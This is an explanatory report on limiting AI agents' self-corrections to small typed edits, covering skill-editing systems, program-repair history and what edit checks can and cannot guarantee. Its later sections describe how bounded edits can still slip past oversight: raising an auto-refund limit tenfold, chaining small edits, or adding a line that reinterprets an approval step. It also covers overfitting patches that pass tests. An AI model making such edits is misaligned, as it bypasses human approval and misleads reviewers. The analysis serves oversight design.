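# Limiting an AI agent's self-corrections to small typed edits: what it does for oversight and where it fails

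## What does it mean to limit an agent's corrections to typed edits?

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools, together with the software that runs it. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines an agent more broadly as a system that perceives its surroundings, acts on them partly on its own, uses tools when a goal requires them, and adapts as circumstances change. An agent handling a travel request may search for hotels, look up a company's travel rules, fill in a booking form, read an error message and try again.

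Many agents also correct themselves after a failure by changing their own output, or the instructions, procedures or tools they will use again. The software around the agent can allow free rewrites, which replace any amount of text or code in any way, or it can accept only typed edits. A typed edit, also called an edit primitive, is a change from a fixed list of operations, each with a declared kind, target and permitted content, such as "add one condition to this step" or "delete this instruction". Developers have adopted the restriction partly because it seems to make agents perform better, and partly because it might make them easier for people to oversee.

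### What an agent can correct

The simplest thing for an agent to correct is its output. If a booking request fails, the agent sends a different one, and the correction doesn't outlast the task. An agent can also correct code, either a program it is writing for someone or the scripts it uses as tools. It can also correct its own instructions, which are often written as skills, reusable natural-language documents that each cover one kind of task. Anthropic introduced skills and released the format as an open standard, and by October 2026 one public directory ranked about 1.5 million of them, according to *SYNAPSE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Some agents store their procedures more formally, as lists of steps with preconditions (what must be true before a step runs) and effects.

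A new version of a skill or procedure changes what the agent does in every later task of that kind, without retraining the model. A retry does not change how the agent handles later tasks. In *ANNEAL*, Hakim, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted a recurring fault in a flight-booking tool. Agents that could only retry or keep notes completed all six later tasks but hit the same fault each time.

A bad correction that persists does harm until somebody notices it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) therefore separates changing a skill from deciding whether to keep the change. The strictest approach is to take that decision away from the agent. Under the rules in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), an agent cannot alter a skill it has loaded unless a human approves, and the system logs every attempt, approved or not, with fingerprints of the text before and after. Typed edits are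 less restrictive than this but more restrictive than letting the agent rewrite freely.

### One failure, corrected twice

In an invented example, loosely modelled on one from Hakim and colleagues, an agent books hotels with a company card. The company bars card payments on certain blackout dates, but the agent's skill doesn't mention them. An employee asks for a room from 10 to 12 April. The card is barred from 10 to 15 April, so the payment fails.

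Here is a free rewrite that the agent might produce, laid out as a reviewer would normally see it, with a minus sign before each old line and a plus sign before each new one:

```diff
  Booking a hotel
- 1. Check that a room is free on the requested dates.
- 2. Check that the traveller has a payment card on file.
- 3. If the rate is non-refundable, ask the traveller first.
- 4. Book the cheapest room within 2 km of the meeting.
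- 5. Send the confirmation to the traveller and the travel desk.
+ 1. Confirm that a room is available and that the payment card
+    on file works on those dates (watch for blackout dates).
+ 2. Book the cheapest suitable room near the meeting, and let
+    the traveller know if the rate is non-refundable.
+ 3. Send a confirmation to the traveller.
```

The new version includes the repair, but it also makes three changes unrelated to the failed payment. The agent used to ask before booking a non-refundable room and now only informs the traveller, the 2 km limit has become "near", and the travel desk is no longer told about bookings. A reviewer finds these changes only by comparing the two versions clause by clause.

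Real rewrites can lose far more. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that rewrote all its accumulated notes at every step. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens (words or pieces of words) long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 percent. After the next rewrite, the notes were 122 tokens long and accuracy was 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent it achieved with no notes. This is a single case chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often losses this large happen.

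The same failure, corrected by one typed edit, might reach the reviewer like this:

```
operation   ADD_PRECONDITION
target      Booking a hotel, step 4
content     no night of the stay is a blackout date for the card
evidence    task 2291: payment refused, card barred 10-15 April
checks      target exists; content is a single condition;
            14 of 14 tests passed
to undo     delete this precondition
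```

```diff
  4. Book the cheapest room within 2 km of the meeting.
+    Only if: no night of the stay is a blackout date for the card.
```

The next time someone asks for a room in a blackout period, the agent finds that the condition fails and looks for another way to pay before it tries to book. The first block is an audit record, which stores what an edit changed, where, on what evidence, and which checks it passed. Working systems keep similar records. *SEPO* (2026), a method for improving prompts, logs each edit with its target and the previous edit. Its sample record also includes a previously working example that the edit had to preserve.

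A patch is one proposed correction, made up of one or more edits. Systems differ widely in how tightly they define those edits. The definition can be strict, as with the precondition above, which can only be a condition. *Scoped Verification for Reliable Long-Horizon Agentic Context Evolution under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses edits that replace a span of text, insert text after a span or delete a span. The model has to quote the span exactly, and an ordinary program copies every other character, but the replacement text can be anything. In *SkillOpt*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) built a system with a patch mode, which makes local edits, and a rewrite mode, which uses suggestions to rewrite the whole skill. They warn that unbounded rewrites can erase useful rules, add incompatible ones or fit the skill too closely to a single failure.

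### Plausible, correct and overfitting patches

The audit record above includes a line about tests, and what a passed test is worth matters for everything that follows. Suppose the booking agent has a small tool that works out whether a stay runs into a blackout period. The answer should be yes if any night of the stay falls on or between the first and last blackout dates. Days are plain numbers here:

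```python
def hits_blackout(arrive, leave, first, last):
    return first <= arrive <= last
```

The function looks only at the day of arrival, so it misses a guest who arrives before the period starts and stays into it. Two patches suggest themselves, each of which replaces the expression after `return`:

```python
# Patch A
return first <= arrive <= last or first < leave <= last

# Patch B
return arrive <= last and leave > first
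```

With a blackout from day 10 to day 15, and three tests, the results are as follows.

| Stay | Right answer | Original | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 12 to 14 (test 1) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Day 2 to 5 (test 2) | no | no | no | no |
| Day 8 to 12 (test 3) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Day 8 to 20 (no test) | yes | no | no | yes |

A plausible patch passes every test available when the agent or tool made it, whether or not it is right. A correct patch gives the intended behaviour, including in cases the tests do not cover. Patches A and B are both plausible, but only Patch B is correct. Patch A checks only the two ends of the stay, so it misses a guest who arrives before the blackout and leaves after it. A patch that is plausible but not correct is called an overfitting patch. *ComPass* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) explains that such patches arise because test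 suites never cover everything a program might do.

The stay from day 8 to day 20 could have served as a held-out test, which people hide from the system that makes the patch and use only to judge the result. The opposite mistake would be a patch that always answered yes. It would fix test 3 but cause a regression in test 2, meaning that the test passed before the patch and fails after it.

A patch is correct here if it meets the requirement, even if it differs from what a human programmer would have written. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 patches judged correct, 45 of which had different code from the developers' own fixes.

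### Five claims for typed edits

The case for typed edits is really five claims, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

1. **The change stays confined.** Everything outside the declared target remains as it was. In the booking example, steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 are the same, character for character, because a program copies them and the model never gets to retype them.
2. **Software can check the change before it runs.** Li and colleagues give this as their reason for using typed edits: a check in advance is possible only if the change comes with a location and a kind, and free rewriting requires neither. A program can confirm that step 4 exists and that the new content is a condition, and refuse the edit otherwise.
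3. **A reviewer can understand the change.** There is one new line to read, next to the failure that prompted it. This is a claim about people, so it takes experiments with people to settle it.
4. **People can trace a later failure to the change.** If the agent starts turning down ordinary bookings in May, an engineer can search the log for edits to step 4 and find the condition, along with the task that led to it.
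5. **People can undo the change.** Returning to the state before an edit is called rollback, and here it means deleting one line. Few systems offer it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works. It also distinguishes restoring stored text from reversing an outside effect such as a payment: deleting the precondition does not refund a room.

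Each of the five claims can hold or fail without the others. Anyone who kept a copy of the old skill can undo a free rewrite, however much of the text it changed. A reviewer may not understand even a one-line edit if its condition refers to a list of restricted cards in another file. A log can contain every edit to step 4 and still not show which edit, or combination of edits, caused the trouble in May. None of the five is a claim that the correction is right. Patch A is wrong, even though it would pass as a model typed edit, with one operation, one target, three passed tests and an easy way to undo it.

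### Why look to program repair

Systems that let agents edit their own skills are very new, and their developers have mostly measured whether the edits improve benchmark scores. Those scores are only indirect evidence about oversight. Automated program repair, which develops tools to fix software bugs without a programmer, has a much longer record of making small edits and checking them with tests.

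*Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) presents a tool that takes a program, at least one test that fails because of the bug, and some tests that pass. The tool deletes statements, swaps them, or inserts new ones, concentrating on the lines that ran during the failing test. It inserts only statements copied from elsewhere in the program. It tries variants until one passes all the tests, then removes any unnecessary edits. The tool repaired ten C programs totaling 63,000 lines, in under 200 seconds on average.

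The same paper's worked example shows that an edit can pass a failing test and still break the function. The example computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, but never stops running if the first number is zero. One variant deletes nearly the whole function and prints the second number. It passes the test that used to fail, but for 1071 and 1029 it gives 1029 instead of 21. Weimer and colleagues needed a further test to exclude this variant, and their final repair adds a single line.

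*Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?* (Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun, 2024) names two observations that make automated program repair workable. The first is that programmers usually fix bugs with small changes, so a tool can limit its search to programs close to the faulty one. The second is that other techniques can point to the lines most likely at fault. Hundreds of repair methods have followed, and companies including Facebook and Bloomberg have used such tools, with developers deciding what to do with the suggestions. Researchers have since rechecked many of the resulting patches with held-out tests and run experiments on the people who review them. Nothing comparable exists yet for agents' edits to their own skills.

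The two fields are fairly directly linked. Li and colleagues treat correcting a skill as a program repair problem and compare their fixed set of operations to the deletions, insertions and swaps of GenProg, the tool that grew out of the 2009 work. Wu and colleagues find that today's coding agents raise the old question of what a passed test proves, now for patches that may span several files.

The comparison is weaker for skills than for code. A repair tool can record exactly which lines of a program ran during a test. A language model interprets a skill, so the results vary from one request to the next, and, as Li and colleagues point out, the only evidence of which instructions the model used is its own report. The track record of repair tools therefore applies most directly to agents that patch code. It probably overstates how well agents can edit their own instructions, because their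 tests are noisier and their faults harder to locate.

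## How is a typed correction proposed, checked and recorded?

Systems that limit an agent to typed edits use variants of the same loop. After a failure, the system picks a place to change, a language model proposes an edit there, and ordinary software checks the proposal. The system then either keeps and logs the edit or restores the previous version. The variants differ in how narrow the permitted edits are and how much the checks can catch.

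### The loop at its simplest

*PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) describes a minimal version of the loop, built to repair scientific papers drafted by a language model. The papers are written in LaTeX, a source format that a typesetting program turns into a PDF. The model sees the source with numbered lines and may answer with one command, `EDIT N M`, followed by new text for lines N to M. The range can cover at most 40 lines.

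Software then runs two checks on the edited file. It first typesets the file and searches the typesetter's log for fatal errors, because the typesetter often produces a PDF even when the source is broken. It then looks up every citation in a list of known sources and every empirical number in the experiment's log. If either check fails, the file on disk stays at the last version that passed.

Yang planted eight kinds of fault in 24 short articles, which made 192 repair jobs, and compared scripted one-line edits with scripted rewrites of whole blocks. Both repaired the fault every time. The rewrite script also included an unrelated change, from "12 layers" to "16 layers", which appeared in all 192 rewrites and none of the one-line edits. Because the change was scripted, the comparison illustrates how a rewrite can damage unrelated text but doesn't measure how often a model would do this.

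In a second, more informative experiment, a model wrote its own edits, and the checks accepted 75 percent of them. All 48 failures came from two kinds of fault and happened because the model tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, but the command cannot delete lines. Yang added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to turn the line into a comment instead. Acceptance rose to 100 percent, but the share of accepted edits that met a strict test of repair fell from 93.75 to 84.9 percent, mostly because the faulty text was still in the file as an inert comment. A second model, given the new prompt, had 87.5 percent of its edits accepted, and nearly all its failures involved a fault that the first model had handled without trouble.

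When an edit fails, PatchWrite rewrites the whole section so that the job still finishes. The restriction to small typed edits therefore holds only as long as the model can produce an acceptable edit.

The checks also don't catch a real citation attached to the wrong sentence. In one job, the model replaced an invented citation with a real one from the same paper's bibliography, but that source supported a different sentence. The edit passed because the software tests only whether a citation is on the list.

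Yang, who is affiliated with the writing platform that uses PatchWrite, suggests that bounded edits, a mechanical check and rollback could work for other tasks. For example, a coding agent could edit one function and run the tests, or a legal assistant could edit one clause and run a compliance checker. Yang has built neither, and leaves open whether the pattern would still work when checks fail in other ways and a wrongly accepted edit does more harm. The pattern is also untested on full-length papers.

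### Proposing an edit to a procedure

PatchWrite limits only the size of an edit, while ANNEAL, built by Hakim and colleagues, also limits its meaning. ANNEAL stores each step of a procedure as an *operator* with a name, parameters, preconditions, effects and a cost. A planner uses these operators to build a plan for each task, so changing one affects every later plan that uses it.

The language model may propose three categories of edit. It can add a precondition, refine an effect (what the step changes when it succeeds), or update a tool schema (the declared format of a tool's inputs). A correction then goes through six stages:

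1. Localization. The system ranks the operators by how likely each is to have caused the failure, using changes in the recorded state, the tool's log and the parser's confidence. In the paper's hotel example, which resembles the blackout case in the previous section, the hotel-booking operator scores 0.92, the highest of 12.
2. Proposal. The model receives the operator, the error and up to ten relevant facts, and fills in a form that admits only the three categories. A parser throws out anything malformed.
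3. Scoring. A formula combines four measures of the patch, and the total has to reach a threshold.
4. Guardrail validation. Two vetoes can each block the patch, whatever its score.
5. Canary testing. The system tries the patch in a sandbox, where a failure has no outside effect.
6. Commit or rollback. The system installs the patch with a record of its origin, or discards it.

After the second stage, the edit is a tuple of four fields: scope, predicate, target and action. Filled in for the hotel repair, it looks roughly like this:

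```
scope       BookHotel
predicate   precondition
target      not_blocked_card(card, dates)
action      add
```

The model makes no decisions after this step. Later decisions follow fixed rules or, in some cases, are made by a person, although one of the four measures in the score uses the model's own probabilities.

### Scores, vetoes and trial runs

The formula is a weighted sum, with a further small deduction if the evaluation overruns its time budget:

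```
score = 0.40 × plausibility + 0.25 × consistency
      + 0.25 × utility      - 0.10 × risk
```

Plausibility compares the probability the model assigns to the patch, given the failure, with the probability it assigns to a minimal baseline edit. It is 0.5 when the two are equal. Consistency is 1 if the patched operator passes a type check and fits the current state and the standing rules, and 0 otherwise. Utility is the share of up to 20 similar past failures that the patch would have prevented, with half credit for partial help. Risk combines the chance of breaking a value rule with the share of the rule pool that the patch affects.

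For the hotel patch, the four values are 0.97, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.122, which give 0.388 + 0.25 + 0.20 - 0.012, or about 0.83. Hakim and colleagues print 0.838. For a second example, they print 0.87, but the formula gives 0.79. The time deduction can't explain the gaps, because it only lowers a score. The differences don't affect either decision, but a logged score is less useful to an auditor who can't reproduce it.

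The threshold of 0.18 is low enough for a patch to clear it even if the patch would have prevented none of the past failures and contradicts a standing rule. Such a patch has zero utility and zero consistency. If the model assigns it no higher probability than the baseline edit, its plausibility is 0.5, and if it also carries no risk, it scores 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20.

By default, ANNEAL sends any patch that scores below 0.5, or whose risk exceeds 0.6, to a person instead of applying it automatically. But a contradictory patch can still score above 0.5. One with a plausibility of 0.9 and a utility of 0.6, for example, scores 0.51. The score alone therefore stops very little, and ANNEAL relies mainly on the vetoes and trial runs to stop bad patches.

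One veto uses a list of rules that mark actions as obligatory, permitted or prohibited. It blocks a patch that makes a prohibited action possible or weakens the condition on an obligatory one, so it can protect only what the list covers. The other veto blocks a patch if the system can't trace its effects with enough confidence, or if the effects spread too widely through the procedure.

In the trial runs, ANNEAL tests the patch on up to eight cases and requires it to pass at least 80 percent of them. With fewer cases, a single failure is enough to reject it. The hotel patch passed five out of five, and the whole repair took 1 minute 47 seconds. A patch that passes these trials is plausible but not necessarily correct.

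### How hard the ANNEAL runs tested the checks

Hakim and colleagues' main comparison consists of 27 runs. Three agents, ANNEAL, ReAct and Reflexion, each worked through three scenarios three times, with 25 tasks per run. ReAct alternates reasoning with actions and carries nothing over between tasks, while Reflexion writes reflections on its own failures. In routine travel planning, all three agents completed every task. With random disruptions added, ReAct fell to 97.3 percent and the others stayed at 100. In e-commerce, Reflexion completed 98.7 percent of tasks, ANNEAL 94.7 percent and ReAct 78.7 percent.

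ANNEAL stands out in separate stress tests, including the flight-booking test from the previous section, rather than in completing tasks. The figures below are the share of later "holdout" tasks in which the planted fault appeared again, even if the agent found a way around it.

| Stress test | ANNEAL | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight booking | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Placing an order | 0% | 83.3% | 72.2% |
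| Placing an order, with reworded requests | 0% | 61.1% | 38.9% |

One accepted patch per run was enough to bring the rate to zero. The faults were artificial, and most were changes in a tool's input format, which is one of the three things ANNEAL can edit. The result is therefore good evidence that a lasting repair works better than repeated workarounds when the fault is one that ANNEAL's permitted edits can fix. ReAct and Reflexion could not edit the operators, so the comparison does not show whether typed edits work better than free rewrites.

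The runs also provide little evidence of how well the checks reject bad edits. ANNEAL's nine runs produced about 14 patches, and the system accepted all of them and rolled none back. When the researchers switched off both vetoes but kept the trial runs, success rates stayed the same. Every proposal may have been good, or some may have been bad in ways that neither the checks nor the later tasks exposed.

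Two small tests target the checks directly. In one, the researchers wrote eight patches, some safe and some not, and ANNEAL handled all eight as expected. In the other, six tasks each called for a change to the login token used when placing an order. ANNEAL referred all six proposals to a person, so none of the tasks recovered. With the checks off, it installed the same repair on the first task and all six recovered. Requiring a person to review authentication changes is reasonable, but here the checks held back an edit that worked. The second test shows that the checks can detect a sensitive edit, but not that they can detect a wrong one.

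### Typed edits to ordinary prose

ANNEAL needs procedures that are already formal, but most skills are written in prose. Li and colleagues' system, Synapse, recovers enough structure from the prose for each edit to specify which part of the skill it changes.

A compiler translates the skill's text into a structured form using fixed rules and no language model. It uses headings to mark sections and turns list items, paragraphs or sentences into instructions. Verbs from a fixed list, such as "read" or "return", become operations. Phrases such as "if" and "provided that" become conditions, and a "When to use" clause becomes a condition on the instruction that follows it. Names in code formatting become data that one instruction can pass to another.

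Anything the rules don't recognise stays in the text, where the agent still reads it. The result is a partial program that shows some of the order, conditions and data flow in the skill and links each instruction to its exact start and end positions in the document.

Synapse offers ten edit operations. They insert, delete or rewrite an instruction, change its strength (must, should, may or never), change its condition, or change how it depends on another instruction. The software lists the operations that are legal at each location, and a language model, the repair model, picks one and supplies the new content. If the target instruction runs from position *a* to position *b*, the software builds the new document as follows:

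```
new skill = old text before a + new content + old text from b onward
```

The software then compiles the new skill and rejects it if any reference fails to resolve. Li and colleagues prove three properties that hold regardless of what the language models return. An accepted patch leaves the text of every untargeted instruction unchanged, the new skill compiles, and the recorded score on a separate set of validation tests never goes down.

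The operation that rewrites an instruction accepts any text as the new instruction, so the operation's type determines where the change is made but hardly limits the content.

### One repair followed to the end

One skill in the experiments is for answering questions about scanned documents. Its instructions are to return only the requested value and to leave out units unless the question asks for them. One document gives a company's total turnover as "41,809.82 crores" (a crore is ten million). With the original skill, the agent answers "41,809.82", which is too small by a factor of ten million.

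The turnover question was held out for testing, so Synapse repaired the agent using other questions on which it had dropped a unit or currency symbol in the same way. For each question, the agent listed the instructions it had used, and the lists pointed to the instruction about units. The repair model received that instruction, the condition that governs it, a nearby condition on choosing between similar strings, and some questions the agent already answered correctly. It proposed one edit, a rewrite of the instruction. Under the new version, the agent keeps a unit or symbol that is visibly part of the value and completes its meaning, and drops one that appears only in a header, another column or the question.

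Synapse then chose the tests for this patch. The repair model had named the failures the patch should fix, some correct answers it should preserve, and some borderline cases. Synapse added every test on which the agent had reported using the edited instruction. It also added the tests that used any instruction that comes just before or after the edited one in the partial program, governs it, or exchanges data with it.

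The last group added a question about a receipt with an amount written out in words. For this question, the agent had reported using the nearby condition on similar strings, but not the edited instruction. Its answer was correct before the edit, but afterwards it included a comma after "Pounds" and was marked wrong because the scoring rule requires an almost exact match.

Synapse accepted the patch despite this regression. It discards a patch that fixes none of the failures that prompted it, and ranks patches that break something below those that don't. This patch had fixed both of its failures, so it went on to the validation tests. It passed more of them than the original skill did, and no later patch replaced it. The final skill answers the turnover question with "41,809.82 crores", while the skills from three competing methods still omit "crores". The final skill also still gets the receipt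 answer wrong.

A stray comma does little harm, but the same rule would also accept a patch that caused a serious regression if it gained enough elsewhere, because the validation total counts a stray comma and a wrong payment equally. Some loss is normal even among accepted patches. In an archive of 20 accepted patches from runs that ended with better scores, 94.6 percent of the tests that had passed before still passed.

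Meeting the formal requirements is weak evidence that an edit works. In two recorded runs, the repair model made 38 proposals, and 37 met all the formal requirements, but only 19 of those fixed any of the failures they were meant to fix. One patch correctly changed a page number from "2 OF 2" to "2", but in total it recovered three answers and broke six. Unlike in the ANNEAL runs, the later checks had plenty to reject.

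The links between instructions added tests for 23 of the 37 patches. To catch every affected test, the selection relies on the agent reporting its use of instructions accurately and on edits having no effect beyond neighbouring instructions, neither of which Li and colleagues measured.

### Does Synapse gain from the types?

Li and colleagues mainly compared Synapse with SkillOpt, the system with separate patch and rewrite modes. They tested on DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, and LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems. They also tested a variant of Synapse without the partial program, in which the repair model edits the text directly and may add or delete up to 120 lines. The table gives the percentage of held-out questions answered correctly.

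| Benchmark and model | Original skill | SkillOpt | Synapse with text editing | Full Synapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA, GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.92 | 82.35 | 84.22 | 86.63 |
| DocVQA, GPT-6 Sol | 77.54 | 86.09 | 87.97 | 90.64 |
| DocVQA, Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.17 | 91.71 | not tested | 95.45 |
| LiveMath, GPT-5.6 Luna | 36.80 | 44.00 | 44.80 | 46.40 |
| LiveMath, GPT-6 Sol | 54.40 | 58.40 | 59.20 | 62.40 |
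| LiveMath, Gemini 3.6 Flash | 32.80 | 34.40 | not tested | 37.60 |

Synapse beats SkillOpt in all six settings, by 3.74 to 4.54 percentage points on DocVQA and 2.40 to 4.00 on LiveMath. The LiveMath gaps are small, equivalent to three to five of the 125 held-out questions. SkillOpt also limits the size of its edits in this comparison, so the result compares tighter limits with looser ones, not with unrestricted editing.

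The text-editing variant comes closer to isolating the effect of the types, and it scores 1.60 to 3.20 points lower than the full system. But in addition to editing text directly, it screens each patch only on the tests that the current skill fails, so it can't detect regressions until validation. Either change could have caused the drop.

Full Synapse's advantage over the variant is modest. On DocVQA with GPT-6 Sol, full Synapse answered 17 questions that the variant missed, and the variant answered 7 that full Synapse missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. The experiments support typed edits and wider screening as a package, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from the types.

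### What goes into the record

ANNEAL stores each accepted patch with the source of the edit, the inputs behind it, the context, a stated reason, a timestamp, a pointer to the original failure and the changes that would undo the patch. Synapse keeps a history of each instruction, including which tests each earlier patch fixed or broke. The repair model can read this history before editing the instruction again.

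*SEPO* gives a fuller example of a record. SEPO improves prompts made of numbered steps with rules under them, and scores each version on a set of training examples. The record below comes from a prompt for alphabetizing a list of words.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Step 3, the rule for formatting the output |
| Previous edit | Added rules under step 2 for counting and sorting the words; fixed 15 examples and broke 4 |
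| Newly broken examples | Example 13 has the right order but uses commas; example 16 puts a word on a new line |
| Example to preserve | Example 17, which already has the right order and format |
| Separate training example | Another answer with commas, which the edit also fixes |
| Change | Renames step 3 and adds a rule: all the words on the final line, separated by single spaces |
| Edit types | RewriteStep, AddRule |
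| Effect | 17 examples fixed, 6 broken; correct answers rise from 20 to 31 out of 50 |
| Decision | Kept |

The entry for the effect is the most useful to a reviewer. A log that gave only the total would show a gain of 11 but not the six examples that had stopped working. SEPO feeds such examples into the next edit. The next accepted edit on this branch added an instruction to check the sorted list against the original words. The total rose to 32, but on one example the model began repeating the word "anaheim" hundreds of times. A later edit replaced the check with an instruction to answer immediately after sorting. A reviewer can see from the log which failure prompted the check, what damage it did and that it was later removed.

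A new version must first beat its parent on three sample examples. SEPO then keeps it if it scores higher overall, solves an example that no other saved version solves, or is shorter. A kept version can therefore have a lower total score than its parent.

SEPO logged about 338 edits over 14 tasks, with three runs each. One edit can contain several operations, so the shares in the table add up to more than 100 percent.

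| Edit type | What changes | Occurrences | Share of edits containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddRule | A new rule within a step | 423 | 75.4% |
| RefineRule | The wording of one rule | 126 | 37.2% |
| DropRule | A rule disappears | 147 | 31.7% |
| MergeRules | Two rules become one | 3 | 0.6% |
| RewriteStep | The main text of a step | 34 | 7.3% |
| SplitStep | One step becomes two | 18 | 4.0% |
| AddStep | A new step | 14 | 3.0% |
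| Backbone | The whole outline | 1 | 0.3% |

Unlike the types in ANNEAL and Synapse, these labels describe a change without restricting it. One call to a language model names the target, and a second returns a complete revised prompt. A program then compares the old and new versions to identify the operations. The model is told to stay within the target, but no software enforces this by copying over the rest of the prompt. The same kind of program could label a free rewrite, so a detailed record doesn't require limiting what the agent may do.

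On five tasks, when the researchers removed the call that names a target, the average prompt grew from 228 to 450 tokens, accuracy fell from 61.1 to 58.0 percent, and individual edits got larger.

SEPO's program infers labels afterwards by matching old rules to new ones with similar characters, so the labels are only as reliable as that comparison. If the similarity is above 0.55, the program normally records a refinement. Otherwise, it usually records one rule dropped and another added. Changing "always ask the customer" to "never ask the customer" would count as a refinement, even though it reverses the instruction, because most of the characters stay the same.

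## What does the restriction guarantee, and what does it rule out?

When an agent may make only typed edits, software can check a correction before the corrected agent runs. It can confirm the type, location and size of the change, and that the rest of the text is unchanged. These checks cover only the form of the edit. Usually, the only way to find out how the agent will then behave is to run it.

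### What software can settle in advance

For the hotel repair, which added one condition to step 4 of the booking skill, the questions divide like this:

| Question | How software answers it | Does the agent have to run? |
|---|---|---|
| Is this operation on the permitted list? | Looks it up | No |
| Does step 4 exist, and may the agent change it? | Looks up the step and its permissions | No |
| Is the edit within the size limit? | Counts lines or characters | No |
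| Is the new skill well formed? | Parses or compiles it | No |
| Is everything outside step 4 the same? | Compares the two versions | No |
| Does the agent now avoid barred cards? | Tries some bookings | Yes |
| Does it still handle the bookings it handled before? | Repeats old bookings | Yes |

The first five answers don't depend on which model proposed the edit or how good it is. The last two cover only the bookings that someone thought to try.

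With ordinary code, an engineer can sometimes rule out an effect by tracing which statements use a changed value. Li and colleagues conclude that this doesn't work for skills, because no relation derived from the text predicts what a language model will do with an edit. Synapse uses the links between instructions to choose which nearby text to show the repair model and which tests to run, but it still has to run the skill to determine an edit's effect.

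Even for a deletion, software can check in advance that the edit names a real block of text, but not whether the agent will need that block later. In *Editing as Language*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents to tidy their own working context, meaning the task description, tool outputs and notes that a model reads at each turn. To produce training examples, they had another model read recordings of finished tasks and release a block for editing only if it could cite the event that ended the block's use. A program then searched the agent's later actions for distinctive strings from the block, such as file paths, and postponed the release if it found any. Both steps require knowing how the task continued, which is impossible while the agent is still working.

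### A small edit with a large effect

In an invented example, a customer service agent pays small refunds itself and passes larger ones to a person. Amounts are in euros.

```python
AUTO_REFUND_LIMIT = 500

def handle(r):
    a = r.amount
    c = r.customer
    if a <= AUTO_REFUND_LIMIT:
        return pay(c, a)
    return ask_person(c, a)
```

One proposed edit changes a single field:

```diff
- AUTO_REFUND_LIMIT = 500
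+ AUTO_REFUND_LIMIT = 5000
```

Another replaces every line in the body of the function, but only to give two variables clearer names:

```diff
-     a = r.amount
-     c = r.customer
-     if a <= AUTO_REFUND_LIMIT:
-         return pay(c, a)
-     return ask_person(c, a)
+     amount = r.amount
+     customer = r.customer
+     if amount <= AUTO_REFUND_LIMIT:
+         return pay(customer, amount)
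+     return ask_person(customer, amount)
```

| Refund requested | Original | One-field edit | Renaming edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (test 1) | pays | pays | pays |
| 300 (test 2) | pays | pays | pays |
| 2,000 (no test) | asks a person | pays | asks a person |
| 12,000 (test 3) | asks a person | asks a person | asks a person |

The one-field edit adds one character. Its target exists, its new value is a valid number, and it passes all three tests, but it lets the agent pay out ten times as much without approval. A size limit would be less likely to stop this edit than the renaming edit, which doesn't change who gets paid.

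Noda, Nemoto and colleagues (2020) raise the same concern in *Experience Report*, after they tried a repair tool on a large business system at Fujitsu. They warn that a random change to a variable holding a server address could send confidential information to a public server, but they don't report that this happened.

A tighter definition of the permitted content would stop the refund edit, for example by requiring a person's approval for any limit above 500 or by barring the agent from editing the field. But someone has to know in advance which fields need such a rule. The rule would also work without typed edits, because a program could read the new limit just as easily from a freely rewritten file. The restriction to typed edits matters more for prose, where a rewrite might change "up to 500 euros" to "modest amounts" and leave a program with no number to check.

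### Many small edits can produce any text

Any text can be turned into any other through insertions and deletions alone. If the old version has *m* lines and the new one has *n*, then *m* deletions followed by *n* insertions are enough. Allowing replacement can reduce the number of edits, but it doesn't make any new text reachable. A list of allowed edit types that includes insertion and deletion therefore doesn't rule out any final version, however short the list is.

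The grammar that Deng and colleagues gave their agents has only three operations: drop a block, rewrite a block, or append a new one. Software checks the address and permissions of each edit and applies the edits in order, and the agent can issue several in one turn. A single rewrite can replace an unlocked block with any text. PatchWrite limits each edit to 40 lines, but ten edits can cover every line of a 400-line file.

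The general relation is simple. Write *d*(*S*, *T*) for the number of line changes needed to get from version *S* to version *T*. If each edit changes at most *k* lines, then after *n* edits

```
d(first version, latest version)  ≤  n × k
```

and the right-hand side grows for as long as the agent keeps editing. The same happens with numbers. Suppose that no single edit may raise the refund limit by more than 10 percent. The limit can go from 500 to 550, then to 605, and the 25th edit can take it to 5,000.

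To limit the result, the system has to measure the total change from a fixed point, such as the version a person last approved. With a total allowance of 20 percent, the refund limit of 500 can't rise above 600, no matter how many edits the agent makes. A total allowance counted in lines is weaker because it limits how much text a reviewer has to compare, but raising the refund limit from 500 to 5,000 would use only one line. Edits that are acceptable one at a time can also be harmful together.

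Some narrower lists do limit what a series of edits can achieve. If the agent may only add preconditions to the refund step, and a program enforces every precondition, then each edit can only reduce the number of cases in which the step runs. No series of such edits could raise the limit. However, the agent also can't repair a step that is already too strict. The guarantee doesn't extend to the agent as a whole, since the planner might issue a voucher instead when the refund step is blocked. ANNEAL's list also includes effects and tool formats, and changing an effect can bring a step into plans that didn't use it before.

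### Unchanged text, changed behaviour

Synapse guarantees that an accepted patch leaves the text of every other instruction unchanged. The agent may still follow those instructions differently, because a language model reads the whole skill, and any part of it can change how the model interprets the rest.

Suppose the refund rules are in a skill written in prose, and step 7 reads "Ask a person before paying any refund above 500 euros". The agent inserts a line near the top that says "Treat goodwill payments as discounts, not refunds." Step 7 hasn't changed, but the agent may now make a goodwill payment of 800 euros without asking anyone. Software such as Deng and colleagues' can lock a block against editing, but locking step 7 wouldn't help, because a lock protects only the block's own text, and text elsewhere in the skill can still change what it means.

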